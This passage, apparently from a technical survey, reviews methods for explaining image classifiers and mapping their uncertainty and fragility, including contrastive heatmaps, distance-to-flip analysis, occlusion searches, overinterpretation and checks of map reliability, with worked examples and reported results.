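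A diffusion model can also be the classifier itself. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) describes a model that rebuilds a scan under each possible diagnosis and chooses the diagnosis with the smallest error. It can also redraw a melanoma as healthy skin. Its accuracy rises when it sets aside its uncertain predictions. This answers the complaint about two black boxes, because the same model makes the prediction and explains it. But it can't explain the predictions of an existing classifier.

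How much the generator should be able to change is also a choice. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that uncertainty can express the main properties people want from any counterfactual. They built one version of their explainer that uses only uncertainty and another that adds distance from the original. Distance seems hard to leave out when explaining a particular picture, because without it the full redraw in the earlier example would rank above the small change.

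### Why this class and not that one

If the user already knows the rival class, heatmaps can show what separates the two without drawing a new picture. Wang and Vasconcelos, in *SCOUT*, call these discriminant explanations, and their GALORE framework later adopted them. The map for the predicted class $a$ against a rival $b$ is

$$D_{i,j} = m_{i,j}(h_a)\,\big[\max m(h_b) - m_{i,j}(h_b)\big]\, m_{i,j}(s)$$

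where $m$ is an attribution map and $s$ is the classifier's confidence. The map is bright where the evidence for $a$ is strong, the evidence for $b$ is weak and the classifier is confident. The ambiguity maps behind insecurities use the same ingredients, but reward evidence for both classes and high uncertainty.

The four-cell cardinal example shows the effect. As before, the cells belong to a larger map whose values run from 0 to 1. Each confidence value is one minus the cell's earlier uncertainty value. The last column is used below.

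| Cell | Cardinal | Summer Tanager, reversed | Confidence | Product | Cardinal minus Summer Tanager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.1 |
| Crest | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| Bill | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.012 | −0.7 |
| Branch | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0 |

The crest now stands out, although the ambiguity map suppressed it. The breast nearly disappears because both species share it.

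The full display shows the cardinal beside a random photograph of a summer tanager, with a map of what marks the second bird as a tanager and not a cardinal. In a published example, the two maps highlight the white throat and yellow bill of a Laysan Albatross and the black throat and bill of a Sooty Albatross. When there are several rival classes, the formula multiplies in a reversed map for each, and the display adds a photograph of each.

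This format has a drawback when the classifier is unsure about a picture. The first map leaves out the cardinal's bill, which caused the doubt, and the second map shows a different bird's bill. A simple remedy would be to compute a reversed map on the original photograph too. Without the confidence factor, the reversed map for Summer Tanager against Cardinal gives the bill 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and no other cell more than 0.09.

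SCOUT's clearest advantage is its speed. An earlier method by Goyal and colleagues searched exhaustively for pieces of the two photographs that would change the label when swapped. On the same graphics card with VGG16, SCOUT processed 26.51 images per second and the earlier method processed 0.02, a more than 1,000-fold difference. With ResNet-50, SCOUT was about 70 times as fast, at 78.54 images per second compared with 1.13.

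The accuracy results are harder to interpret. Wang and Vasconcelos counted a bird part as distinguishing two species if the key for insecurities didn't list it as ambiguous, so 80 percent of all combinations qualified. When the rival species was random, SCOUT's precision was 0.84 with VGG16 and 0.81 with ResNet-50, compared with 0.76 and 0.77 for the exhaustive search, but a randomly chosen part would score about 0.80. When the rival was a weaker network's prediction, which was usually a similar species, SCOUT scored 0.64 and 0.60 against 0.56 and 0.57. A randomly chosen part would score lower for similar species, but we don't know how much lower, so these results show only that SCOUT beats the exhaustive search.

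The comparison used the top probability as the confidence score, so the formula in effect multiplied the predicted class's heatmap by itself. The separate easiness score worked best for similar species, as it did with insecurities.

Unlike the exhaustive search, SCOUT also never tests its explanation by changing the picture. A practitioner can do so by covering the highlighted crest and checking whether the probability of Cardinal falls. Wang and Vasconcelos acknowledge that some researchers reserve the word "counterfactual" for methods that produce an altered example. In a small teaching experiment, people who used SCOUT's displays to learn to distinguish two warblers did well, but the experiment didn't test whether the displays describe the network accurately.

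### Contrast from a single gradient

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) modifies Grad-CAM to answer the question "Why P, rather than Q?", where P is the predicted class and Q is another class. It replaces the gradient of P's score with the gradient of the loss that the network would have if Q were the correct label. For a photograph of a spoonbill, the ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap covers the body. The heatmap for "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" highlights the neck, which lacks the flamingo's S shape.

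Writing out the gradient shows what such a map contains. With the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\log h_Q$, and before any clipping or rescaling, it is

$$\sum_k h_k\, G_k - G_Q$$

where $G_k$ is the Grad-CAM map for the raw score of class $k$. It is the average of all the class maps, weighted by probability, minus the map for Q. If the cardinal's only rival is Summer Tanager, this becomes 0.76 times the Cardinal map minus the Summer Tanager map. Treating the four-cell values as contributions to the raw scores, the result is proportional to the last column of the table above. One map thus shows both the crest, as evidence for Cardinal, and the bill, as evidence against it, provided that the display keeps negative values.

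The case most relevant to uncertainty is when Q is the predicted class, because the map then marks whatever keeps the network from being fully confident. In a picture of a bull mastiff and a cat, Prabhushankar and colleagues found that the map highlighted the cat. With only two classes, the formula gives 0.24 × (Summer Tanager map − Cardinal map), which is the previous map with its sign reversed. The new map adds information only when several rival classes share the remaining probability.

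The choice of Q often makes little difference to the map. For the bull mastiff, most of the 999 possible contrasts in ImageNet gave nearly the same map, centred on the dog's face. Only contrasts with similar breeds marked something more specific, such as the snout when Q was a boxer. The contrast is therefore worth computing mainly for the runner-up and other close alternatives. Prabhushankar and colleagues judged these maps by eye and didn't measure how often they marked the right part.

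In a later overview, *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022) distinguish this question from "What if not P?", which asks what the network would have answered without the evidence for its prediction. For the same picture, the answer is the cat. They call all these explanations "observed" because the methods work from the finished prediction and never alter the photograph. This makes the methods fast, but actually removing the cat or redrawing the bill could have a different effect from the one the map suggests.

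## Finding the regions where a small change flips the label

Fragility depends on both the size of the predicted class's lead and how fast that lead shrinks as the pixels change. It differs from uncertainty because confidence reflects only the size of the lead.

### The distance to a flip

Let $g_k(x)$ be the predicted class's lead over class $k$ in raw scores, before the softmax. If the lead shrank at a constant rate, the smallest change that closed it would have length

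$$d_k(x) = \frac{g_k(x)}{\lVert \nabla_x g_k(x) \rVert_2}$$

The denominator is the norm of the lead's gradient, which measures how fast the lead falls when the pixels change in the direction that reduces it fastest. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Two hypothetical images, each with two possible classes, show how the formula distinguishes fragility from doubt.

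| Picture | Lead | Confidence | Gradient norm | Distance to a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 98 percent | 20 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.4 | 60 percent | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The more confident prediction is four times closer to flipping its label. On a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, a change of length 0.2 spread evenly across all the colour values would move each one by less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

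With more than two classes, the distance to a flip is the smallest $d_k$, and the nearest class may not be the runner-up. For example, a runner-up that trails by 2 with a gradient norm of 4 is 0.5 away, while a third class that trails by 3 with a gradient norm of 10 is only 0.3 away.

Real networks' outputs don't change at a constant rate, so *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) repeats the calculation. It moves the picture to the estimated boundary, recomputes the leads and gradients there, and continues until the label changes. It doesn't always find the smallest change, but the changes it finds are small, averaging 20 percent of the picture's own length for a small network on MNIST digits, 2.3 percent for a CIFAR-10 network and 0.19 percent for GoogLeNet on ImageNet. A cruder one-step attack needed changes about 25 times as large on GoogLeNet, so a weak search can make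 a classifier look much sturdier than it is.

The formula also gives a simple fragility map. If only the pixels in one region may change, the denominator becomes the norm of the gradient within that region. Suppose the first picture shows a bird, and the gradient has norm 16 on the bill, 12 on the crest and almost nothing elsewhere (16² + 12² = 20²). A change confined to the bill then needs length 0.25 to flip the label, and one confined to the crest needs 0.33. One backward pass gives these distances for every region. The regions should have equal areas, because adding pixels to a region can only shorten its distance.

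### When confidence is a good enough guide

The two invented pictures have gradient norms that differ by a factor of 40. If the norm were the same for every picture, the lead alone would rank them by fragility. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested how well the lead does this on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. They used an attack to estimate each test picture's distance to a flip and compared that distance with the lead. The correlation reached 0.86 and was strong for all but two networks, where it was much weaker. A developer with a robustly trained network can therefore probably use the lead as a quick fragility score, after checking it against an attack on a sample of pictures. The comparison is less informative for ordinary networks, because an attack can flip almost every picture.

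Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild, non-adversarial changes, such as compression and blur, to each picture and counted how often the label stayed the same. The size of a change poorly predicted how often it flipped the label. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression flipped 21.7 percent of predictions, while brightening by a tenth flipped only 2.8 percent, even though brightening changed the pictures twice as much.

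Their results also suggest that fragile predictions should not be treated as wrong ones. A score combining label survival with changes in confidence detected errors on clean pictures less well than the top probability alone (0.819 compared with 0.876, where 0.5 is guessing). Label survival by itself was no better than guessing among predictions made with at least 90 percent confidence. On tiny retinal scans, four convolutional networks kept their labels in 91 to 93 percent of the trials but were right on only 62 to 65 percent of the scans. (One of the six changes, a two-degree rotation, had no effect on pictures that small.) Stability did help detect pictures that someone had tampered with, separating them from clean ones with a score of 0.83. The top probability scored 0.37 on the same task because attacked pictures tended to get higher confidence than clean ones.

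Kalita and Singh also offer a way to identify pictures that need no fragility map. The developer applies the six changes to a batch of unlabelled pictures and records, for each picture, the largest distance the raw scores move, multiplied by √2. With 1,000 pictures and an accepted risk of 5 percent, the threshold is the 951st smallest of these values. A new picture passes if its lead exceeds the threshold. The chance that a picture passes and one of the six changes still flips its label is at most 5 percent, provided new pictures come from the same source as the batch. The bound held in all 84 runs, but it does not cover other changes, including attacks.

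Small changes to the classifier can also flip the label. *Robustness quantification* (2025) measures how far a classifier's probabilities can shift before a particular prediction changes. This is useful when training data are scarce, but it doesn't identify any region of the image.

### Covering regions one at a time and together

Occlusion is the oldest and simplest way to test regions. The developer covers one region with black, grey or a blur, classifies the picture again, records the original label's remaining lead, and repeats this for every region. A negative lead means the label flipped. Covering a region is a large change, so occlusion measures how much the label depends on the region's content but doesn't show how small a change would flip the label.

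Occluding one region at a time fails when either of two regions is enough for the network to recognize the object. Suppose a network identifies a bird with probability 0.96 and can do so from either the head or the wing. Covering the head lowers the probability to 0.95, covering the wing lowers it to 0.93, and covering both lowers it to 0.30. A map of single occlusions would mark neither part as important. Testing combinations of regions solves this, but as with Shapley values, there are too many to try them all, since an image cut into 49 patches has more than 500 trillion combinations.

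Structured attention graphs make the search manageable. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, look for small sets of patches that are enough for the label by themselves:

1. Cut the picture into 7 by 7 patches and compute an ordinary heatmap to guide the search.
2. Start several candidate sets, each containing one of the highest-ranked patches, with the rest of the picture hidden.
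3. Try adding each of the 15 best remaining patches to each set, and keep only the sets with the highest confidence.
4. Stop when a set reaches 90 percent of the confidence on the whole picture.
5. Choose three of the finished sets that overlap as little as possible.
6. Delete one patch at a time from each set, record the confidence, and continue from the results that stay above 40 percent.

The display is a branching diagram with the three sufficient sets at the top. Each step down removes a patch and shows the classifier's new confidence. In the published example, the classifier can confidently label the image "goldfinch" from any one of three separate parts of the bird, which a single heatmap would not show.

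Shitole and colleagues ran the search on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet with a VGG network. Ten patches or fewer, at most about a fifth of the area, were enough for 80 percent of the pictures, but for only about half when they added patches in the order given by Grad-CAM. They report an average of nearly two sufficient sets per picture with no patch in common, but their breakdown gives only one such set for 79 percent of pictures and two for 15 percent, which would put the average near 1.2. Pictures with several such sets may therefore be the exception. Building one graph took 20 to 38 seconds, compared with under 4 for Grad-CAM.

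These graphs are most useful to a developer when the label is wrong. The network labelled one picture of a seashore "shopping cart". Its confidence was above 83 percent when only a coastal fence and its reflection were visible, and 52 percent with the fence alone. The reflection wasn't enough by itself. The obvious next steps are to test other pictures of fences and to check whether the training set has any fences by the sea. In a small study, people who used such graphs were better than people who used heatmaps at predicting the effect of covering parts of a picture.

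The percentages describe pictures in which nearly everything is already hidden. Deleting a patch might lower the confidence from 83 to 52 percent in the graph but have no effect in the full photograph, where another region could support the same label. To find out whether a patch could flip the label in normal use, the developer still has to cover it in the full photograph.

### The smallest flip within a region

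Covering has a built-in bias, because the effect depends on how much the cover differs from what was there. Black paint changes a white dog a great deal and a black dog hardly at all. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, avoid the choice of cover by searching for the smallest change of any kind within a set of pixels $S$ that flips the label:

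$$\varepsilon_S = \min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \ \text{ and } \ \delta = 0 \text{ outside } S$$

Here $f$ gives the predicted label. A small $\varepsilon_S$ means the region is fragile. A good set of important pixels should have a small $\varepsilon_S$, while the remaining pixels should need a large change to flip the label. Finding the exact minimum is intractable for modern networks, so the researchers used an adversarial attack restricted to the region. The attack can find a change that flips the label, but it may miss a smaller one. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) replaces the attack with verification methods that give guaranteed bounds.

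The Greedy-AS algorithm builds the set of important pixels step by step. At each step, it attacks many random groups of the remaining pixels along with those already chosen, because choosing the best single pixel each time would miss pixels that matter only together. It then fits a linear model to estimate how much each pixel shortens the distance to a flip, and adds the pixels that shorten it most to the set.

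The table gives results averaged over 100 pictures per dataset. Each number is the area under a curve that plots flip distance against the number of top-ranked pixels, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Ranking of pixels | MNIST, changing the top pixels (lower is better) | MNIST, changing the rest (higher is better) | ImageNet, changing the top pixels (lower is better) | ImageNet, changing the rest (higher is better) |
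|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 98.01 | 43.97 | 31.62 |
| Plain gradient | 91.72 | 88.00 | 45.53 | 27.13 |
| SHAP | 101.49 | 75.48 | 60.02 | 18.25 |
| Occlusion, one at a time | 104.38 | 74.14 | 58.46 | 22.29 |
| Random | 193.75 | 64.44 | 56.11 | 17.98 |

Greedy-AS's win is expected, since it optimises these measures directly. The plain gradient's second place, close behind on ImageNet, is more informative because it suggests that a one-pass gradient map is a sensible first display. Occlusion did slightly worse than a random ranking in one ImageNet column. Random pixels are scattered over the whole picture, which probably helps an attack more than a compact patch does.

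On digits, the maps also mark empty areas. For a 7, Greedy-AS highlights black background where added ink would produce a 4 or a 0. Occlusion with black can't find these areas, because painting black on black changes nothing. The search can also target a particular class. When the target for a 7 is 9, it marks the upper left, where a stroke would close the loop. When the target is 2, it marks the lower right, where a horizontal stroke is missing.

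*Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) finds compact edits that make a classifier assign an image to a chosen class, with examples from MNIST and Flowers-102. It also extends the confusion matrix, the standard table of true classes against predicted ones, to estimate how likely each change of class is when inputs vary within a set tolerance. Developers can use these estimates to decide which pairs of classes in a dataset to examine, then use a region map to see where individual images are vulnerable.

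### Using the attack itself as the explanation

The altered picture from an adversarial attack could serve as a counterfactual explanation, but on an ordinary network the alteration looks like static. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) found that the alteration becomes readable on a network trained to resist attacks (*Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*).

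Their training adds a penalty on the squared gradient of a randomly chosen class score with respect to the pixels. This shrinks the denominator in the distance formula, so flipping the label takes a larger change. The most robust version also trains on attacked pictures. To explain a prediction, the method repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises a chosen class's probability fastest, shrinking the total change whenever it exceeds a set size. It then shows the altered picture and its difference from the original.

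In one CIFAR-10 example, the network correctly labelled a picture "cat". The change that made it more confident darkened the cat's body and removed most of its face, so Woods and colleagues infer that the face had counted against the label. That change raised the probability of "cat" to only 0.31, while a change of the same size towards "truck" gave "truck" a probability of 0.57. The original label doesn't reveal that the network could be made more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one. In another example, changing a photograph towards "donut" added a hole to the sandwich in it.

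These changes aren't small. The CIFAR-10 network comparisons used changes of 0.15 on a scale where turning a black picture white counts as 1, and a change of 0.01 is practically invisible. The display therefore shows which features raise a class's score, not the smallest change that would flip the label. The researchers also interpreted the results themselves, by eye, on a handful of pictures.

Robust training lowers accuracy substantially. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had an accuracy of 92.2 percent, the network trained on attacked pictures had 87.4, and the network used for the published examples had 68.4. However, that last network still did better than guessing under attacks of up to about 0.07, compared with 0.03 for the network trained on attacked pictures. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026), adversarial training also lowered accuracy,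 from 90.9 to 80.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3 to 70.8 percent on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It made heatmaps sparser, but not steadier in every respect.

If a developer trains a robust copy of a network just to get readable explanations, those explanations describe the copy. The deployed network may rely on patterns that the copy has learned to ignore. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes such patterns in medical images. They look like noise to people but help the classifier, so an explanation that looks like static may be accurate for the deployed network.

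### Confident on pixels that mean nothing to people

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) shows how few pixels a network can need to make a confident prediction. The procedure masks pixels one by one, always choosing the pixel whose removal lowers the confidence least, until only a small set that still supports a confident prediction remains. For large images, a faster version uses gradients to mask many pixels at a time.

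On CIFAR-10, fewer than 5 percent of the pixels, or about 50, were enough on average for 99 percent confidence. A ResNet20 network classified 92.5 percent of test pictures correctly, whether it received whole pictures or only the selected 5 percent of pixels. With a random 5 percent, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Four people who saw the selected pixels named the right class 19 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. On ImageNet, an Inception network needed 9 percent of the picture on average for 90 percent confidence, and those pixels often lay near the border. In a picture of a pizza, for example, they traced the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light they lay in the sky.

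Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that the network is confident of a class based on pixels where people see no evidence for it. A display of the sufficient pixels can show a developer what to test. If the sky is enough for "traffic light", the developer can try pictures of traffic lights in front of buildings and of skies without traffic lights. The size of the sufficient set is also informative, because misclassified pictures had smaller sets than correctly classified ones, even though the network was less confident about them.

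The pixel sets are specific to one network. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting point, correctly classified just 26 percent of the sets selected for the first, compared with 95 percent for the first network itself. The developer therefore has to recompute the display after any retraining. The experiment shows that a few pixels can support a label on their own, but not that changing those pixels in the full picture would flip the label.

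### Pictures unlike anything in the training data

A photograph with 95 percent of its pixels masked, or one of a bird with a black square over its head, resembles nothing in the training set. The network's response may reflect how strange the picture is more than how important the missing part is. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) argues that even methods that try to make natural-looking changes can't guarantee that the result lies within the model's distribution. It proposes tests that vary the model or the data instead of damaging the test picture.

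One response is to hide patches with a blur instead of black squares. Shitole and colleagues found that blurring let them explain more pictures with the same number of patches, probably because black squares create false edges. Blurring reduces the problem, but this result also shows that the explanation depends on how the patches are hidden.

Hsieh and colleagues replace the cover with small changes that leave the picture looking almost the same. A picture can look the same to people and still be atypical of the training data, because attacks search for combinations of pixel values on which the network behaves badly, and natural photographs may never contain them. Mild everyday changes are less likely to have this problem. Kalita and Singh had a vision-language model label 360 of their altered pictures without showing it the originals' labels, and it gave every picture its original class.

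To answer the objection, Carter and colleagues trained new networks only on pictures reduced to the selected 5 percent of pixels, so that such pictures were no longer unfamiliar. A new ResNet20 reached 92.5 percent accuracy on reduced test pictures, compared with 50 percent when the training and test pixels were chosen at random. They conclude that the selected pixels carry real statistical signals. But the network that selected the pixels had access to the whole picture, so the pattern of remaining pixels may reveal its prediction, and the new network could have learned to use that pattern. These accuracies fit both explanations. Selecting the pixels without regard to the predicted class would help to tell them apart.

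How much the objection matters depends on what the developer wants to learn. A developer who wants to know whether dirt on the lens could flip a label should test blotches, however rare they are in the training set. One who wants to know what the network relies on in clean pictures can cover random regions of the same size with the same material as a control. If covering those regions flips the label about as often as covering the highlighted one, the cover itself is probably causing the flips.

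## Checking an uncertainty map before relying on it

A map of a classifier's uncertainty can look convincing and still mark the wrong pixels. There is no ground truth to compare it with, so developers can only test it indirectly, by changing the picture, the network or the random seed and checking whether the map responds as it should. These checks are most useful on pictures with high uncertainty scores, because those are the pictures people will want a map for.

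### Six checks a machine can run

1. Compute the map again with a new random seed. If the order of the regions stays nearly the same, chance had little influence on it. If the order changes, the map needs more dropout runs or an explanation method that doesn't rely on sampling.
2. Add faint noise to the picture or shift it by a few pixels, and keep the copies whose uncertainty score hardly moves. The map should hardly move either. If it does, its details mean little.
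3. Replace the network's weights with random numbers. The map should change completely, and one that still outlines the bird fails.
4. Corrupt one patch at a known location. If the uncertainty score rises, the map should now mark the patch, and a map that doesn't has missed a cause that the developer planted. If the score doesn't rise, the trial shows nothing either way.
5. Blur the marked regions, strongest first, and recompute the uncertainty after each step. It should fall faster than it does for random regions of the same size. A failure can mean that the map is wrong or that the blur created new uncertainty.
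6. Remove the marked pixels from the training and test pictures, retrain the network and measure its accuracy. If accuracy holds up, the network could do without those pixels. If it drops, they also carried evidence for correct answers.

No single check is enough. A map that is identical for every picture passes the first two perfectly.

### Blurring and retraining

The fifth check needs the random regions as a control because blurring can itself add uncertainty. Suppose a picture has an uncertainty of 0.8 bits. Blurring the marked region raises this to 0.9, and blurring random regions of the same size raises it to 1.2 on average. The map has probably found a source of the uncertainty, because blurring the marked region raised uncertainty less than blurring random regions did. Without the control, the developer would have seen only the increase and rejected a useful map.

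Retraining is supposed to remove this problem by including damaged pictures in the network's training data. Wang and colleagues used it to compare egRUE with the same reconstruction error, unweighted. They removed the features that each method marked as uncertain, retrained the model, and measured how well it separated patients with colorectal cancer from the rest. Performance was generally higher and steadier after removing egRUE's features, which they take as a sign that egRUE finds the true sources of uncertainty. But a method that marked only useless features would also pass this test, since removing them wouldn't hurt performance. The plotted results also come from a table of patient data, so they don't show how well egRUE works on images.

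For images, the same paper uses a test that needs less computation. It removes 10 to 90 percent of the pixels without retraining the classifier and records the area under the accuracy curve. On blood cells, egRUE's importance weights scored 0.148, compared with 0.144 for integrated gradients, 0.138 for guided backpropagation and 0.133 for Grad-CAM. If the area covers exactly that range, 0.148 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 18.5 percent. Always guessing the most common of the eight cell types would be right about 19.5 percent of the time. The classifier had apparently stopped working over most of that range, so small differences between the methods don't mean much.

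### Shifted pictures and random weights

Wang and Vasconcelos applied the second and third checks to GALORE. They moved test photographs by 1 to 10 pixels in four directions and measured how much the new regions overlapped the old ones. The average overlap was almost always above 75 percent.

That is reassuring, but the test was mild. With the usual input of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of VGG16's last grid covers 16 by 16 pixels, so even the largest shift was smaller than one cell. Large regions also overlap heavily regardless of the method. A stricter test would shift the image by 20 or 30 pixels, shift the new map back by the same amount, and report the overlap separately for small regions.

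The random-weight test compared trained and untrained networks on the bird photographs, using an answer key of parts that look alike in two species. The trained networks always scored better, especially with Score-CAM. But this comparison has the same weakness as the random baseline for insecurities, because an untrained network also picks its candidate species more or less at random. Computing both maps for the same pair of species would remove this weakness.

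### Eighteen combinations on wine and digits

The 2026 comparison by Schiller and colleagues is the broadest test of uncertainty maps so far. They made each map with the covariance method, keeping only the diagonal. They produced the repeated runs with Monte Carlo dropout or with dropconnect, which switches off single connections instead of whole units.

On the Wine Quality dataset, a table with 11 measurements per wine, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, integrated gradients, gradient times input, SHAP and LIME. On the other dataset, the MNIST digits, they replaced SHAP and LIME with GradientSHAP because purely perturbation-based methods were too slow. This gave 18 combinations in total. They trained small networks on five different splits of each dataset and tested 100 random examples per split.

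The table gives the range of scores across explanation methods. "Deterministic" refers to the first three methods, and the SHAP and LIME column covers both dropout and dropconnect.

| Check | Wine, deterministic, dropout | Wine, deterministic, dropconnect | Wine, SHAP and LIME | Digits, dropout | Digits, dropconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rank order with new seeds (higher is better) | 0.961 to 0.967 | 0.965 to 0.975 | 0.005 to 0.128 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
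| Same direction with new seeds (higher is better) | 0.976 to 0.979 | 0.976 to 0.988 | 0.947 to 0.964 | 0.975 to 0.994 | 0.982 to 0.991 |
| Change after a small perturbation (lower is better) | 24 to 26 | 35 to 46 | 4.5 to 510 | 0 to 0.001 | 0 to 0.037 |
| Rise in rank of a corrupted part (higher is better) | 0.715 to 0.719 | 0.695 to 0.715 | −2.012 to −0.498 | −0.406 to −0.144 | −0.440 to −0.170 |
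| Area under the removal curve (lower is better) | 1.115 to 1.124 | 0.891 to 0.898 | 0.941 to 1.219 | 0.745 to 0.749 | 0.490 to 0.512 |
| Spread of the map (lower is more compact) | 1.695 to 1.722 | 1.567 to 1.689 | 2.356 to 2.378 | 3.321 to 4.043 | 3.372 to 3.964 |

In the first two rows, the rank order of the SHAP and LIME maps was barely repeatable, yet their cosine similarity, which measures whether two maps point in the same direction, was about 0.95. The last row shows that their spread was close to 2.398, the maximum for 11 features, so both methods had divided the uncertainty almost evenly among the features. Two nearly flat maps point in almost the same direction whatever their order. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and a rank correlation of −0.5. Rank correlation is therefore the better check for readers who want to know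 which region comes first.

The perturbation score divides the relative change in the map by the relative change in the input and takes the worst result from up to 50 altered copies of the input. The score becomes very large when the original map has values near zero. A few extreme cases dominated the averages on the wine data, so a median would be more useful. SHAP got the best score here even though it was barely repeatable.

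The corruption score is a column's old rank minus its new rank, divided by the old rank. On wine, the researchers set one column at a time to an extreme value. The average score would be 0.73 if the corrupted column always moved to first place, −0.65 if the new order were random and −2.02 if the column always fell to last place. The deterministic methods did almost as well as possible. SHAP, at about −0.50, was close to random, and LIME, at −2.01, put the corrupted column last nearly every time. The good scores are partly automatic, because an extreme value tends to make a column's contribution larger and more variable.

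On the digits, corrupted patches fell in rank on average under every method, with scores from −0.14 to −0.44. These scores may exaggerate the failure, because a few large falls can outweigh many rises. A patch that climbs from rank 10 to rank 1 gains 0.9, while one that drops from 10 to 100 loses 9. The corruption inverted the colours, turning white strokes black. If black has the value zero, gradient times input assigns those pixels no contribution, so a stroke that ranked near the top drops to the bottom. Schiller and colleagues also suspect a problem with the perturbation or the score. The score counts every inverted patch, whether or not inverting it made the network less certain.

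### Dropout, dropconnect and disagreement between the checks

Dropconnect had the better removal scores on both datasets. It also did better on a new check, which compares each map with a formula for what dropout should do to it:

$$u_i = p(1-p)\sum_j J_{ij}^2\, a_j^2$$

Here $p$ is the chance of switching off a unit, $a_j$ is that unit's activation, and $J_{ij}$ is how fast feature $i$'s heatmap value changes with that activation. For dropconnect, connection weights replace the activations. On the wine dataset, the deterministic methods' rank correlations with this formula were 0.69 to 0.90 under dropout and about 0.98 under dropconnect.

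Dropconnect's high agreement between sampling and the formula is weak evidence that it gives better maps. To save computation, the researchers used dropconnect only in the last layer, while dropout affected every fully connected layer. The formula assumes that effects add up linearly, and a network's raw output does depend linearly on its last layer's weights, so high agreement was nearly guaranteed for dropconnect. Agreement shows that sampling has reproduced the formula, but the map may still not have found what confused the network.

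The checks barely agreed with one another. Schiller and colleagues compared the corruption score with the formula score, since both are supposed to measure whether an explanation assigns uncertainty to the right features. Across individual wines, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.09, and on digits they were also near zero. The researchers conclude that the two scores capture different aspects of quality, but it's also possible that one of them doesn't measure quality very well.

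The removal score's results on one dataset did not hold on the other. Different explanation methods largely agreed on which wine examples had good maps, with a correlation of 0.82, but the correlation on digits was 0.04. The four methods also had nearly identical removal scores on digits, so a developer couldn't use this check to choose between them.

These results are weak evidence about photographs. An MNIST picture shows one object on an empty background, and most digits are easy to classify. The researchers chose test examples at random rather than for their uncertainty, so many of the maps probably had very little uncertainty to explain. Schiller and colleagues attribute some of the odd scores to low variance. Tests on digits also can't show whether a map separates a bird from the leaves behind it, or finds the bill when the whole head is in view. The rank correlations of 1.000 may mean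 that the check is too insensitive for images. The researchers fairly describe the study as an illustration of the checks, and a developer should rerun them on uncertain pictures from the intended use.

### Maps change most where the model is least certain

Explanations may be least dependable for the images that need an uncertainty map. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested this mainly on tabular data. They sorted predictions into three groups by epistemic uncertainty, added noise to the inputs, and checked whether SHAP still ranked the features in the same order. In all three datasets they split this way, the ranking was most stable in the most certain group, a little less stable in the middle group and much less stable in the least certain group.

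They also looked at the effect of explaining only the more certain half of the predictions. They called an explanation stable if its rank agreement with the clean version was at least 0.7, where 1 means an identical order.

| Dataset | Stable, all explanations | Stable, more certain half | Stable, less certain half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 64 percent | 73.5 percent | 55 percent |
| Dry beans | 81 percent | 99.6 percent | 63 percent |
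| Rice | 88 percent | 100 percent | 75 percent |

The first and last columns follow from the precision and recall that Mikriukov and colleagues report. They show that explanations with high uncertainty are more likely to be unstable, but most explanations in the less certain half were still stable. In an exception to the overall pattern, keeping only the more certain half slightly lowered average stability, from 0.747 to 0.725, when a neural network and LIME replaced the random forest and SHAP on the wine data.

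The evidence on faithfulness is harder to interpret. Removing the features that SHAP ranked highest changed confident predictions much more than uncertain ones. But a confident prediction can drop further, so part of the difference would appear even if both explanations were equally good. In a second test that avoids this problem, the researchers added columns of noise and retrained the models. SHAP assigned those columns a larger share of the attribution when predictions were uncertain.

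The image test used photographs of tomato leaves in three classes. As noise increased in photographs of 100 leaves, average uncertainty rose and the heatmaps became less similar to the originals, with a perfect negative correlation across noise levels. Any two averages that move steadily in opposite directions as noise increases will produce such a correlation, so it doesn't show that the leaves with higher uncertainty had less stable heatmaps. A few published examples suggest that they did. Under the strongest noise, similarity stayed above 0.47 for the leaves with low uncertainty and was about 0.3 for those with high uncertainty.

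All of these tests used explanations of predictions, not of uncertainty, but there is at least one reason to expect the same problem with uncertainty maps. With one network and two classes, the gradient of entropy changes sign when the more probable class changes. If faint noise turns a probability of 0.52 into 0.48, the whole map reverses sign, although the uncertainty score stays the same.

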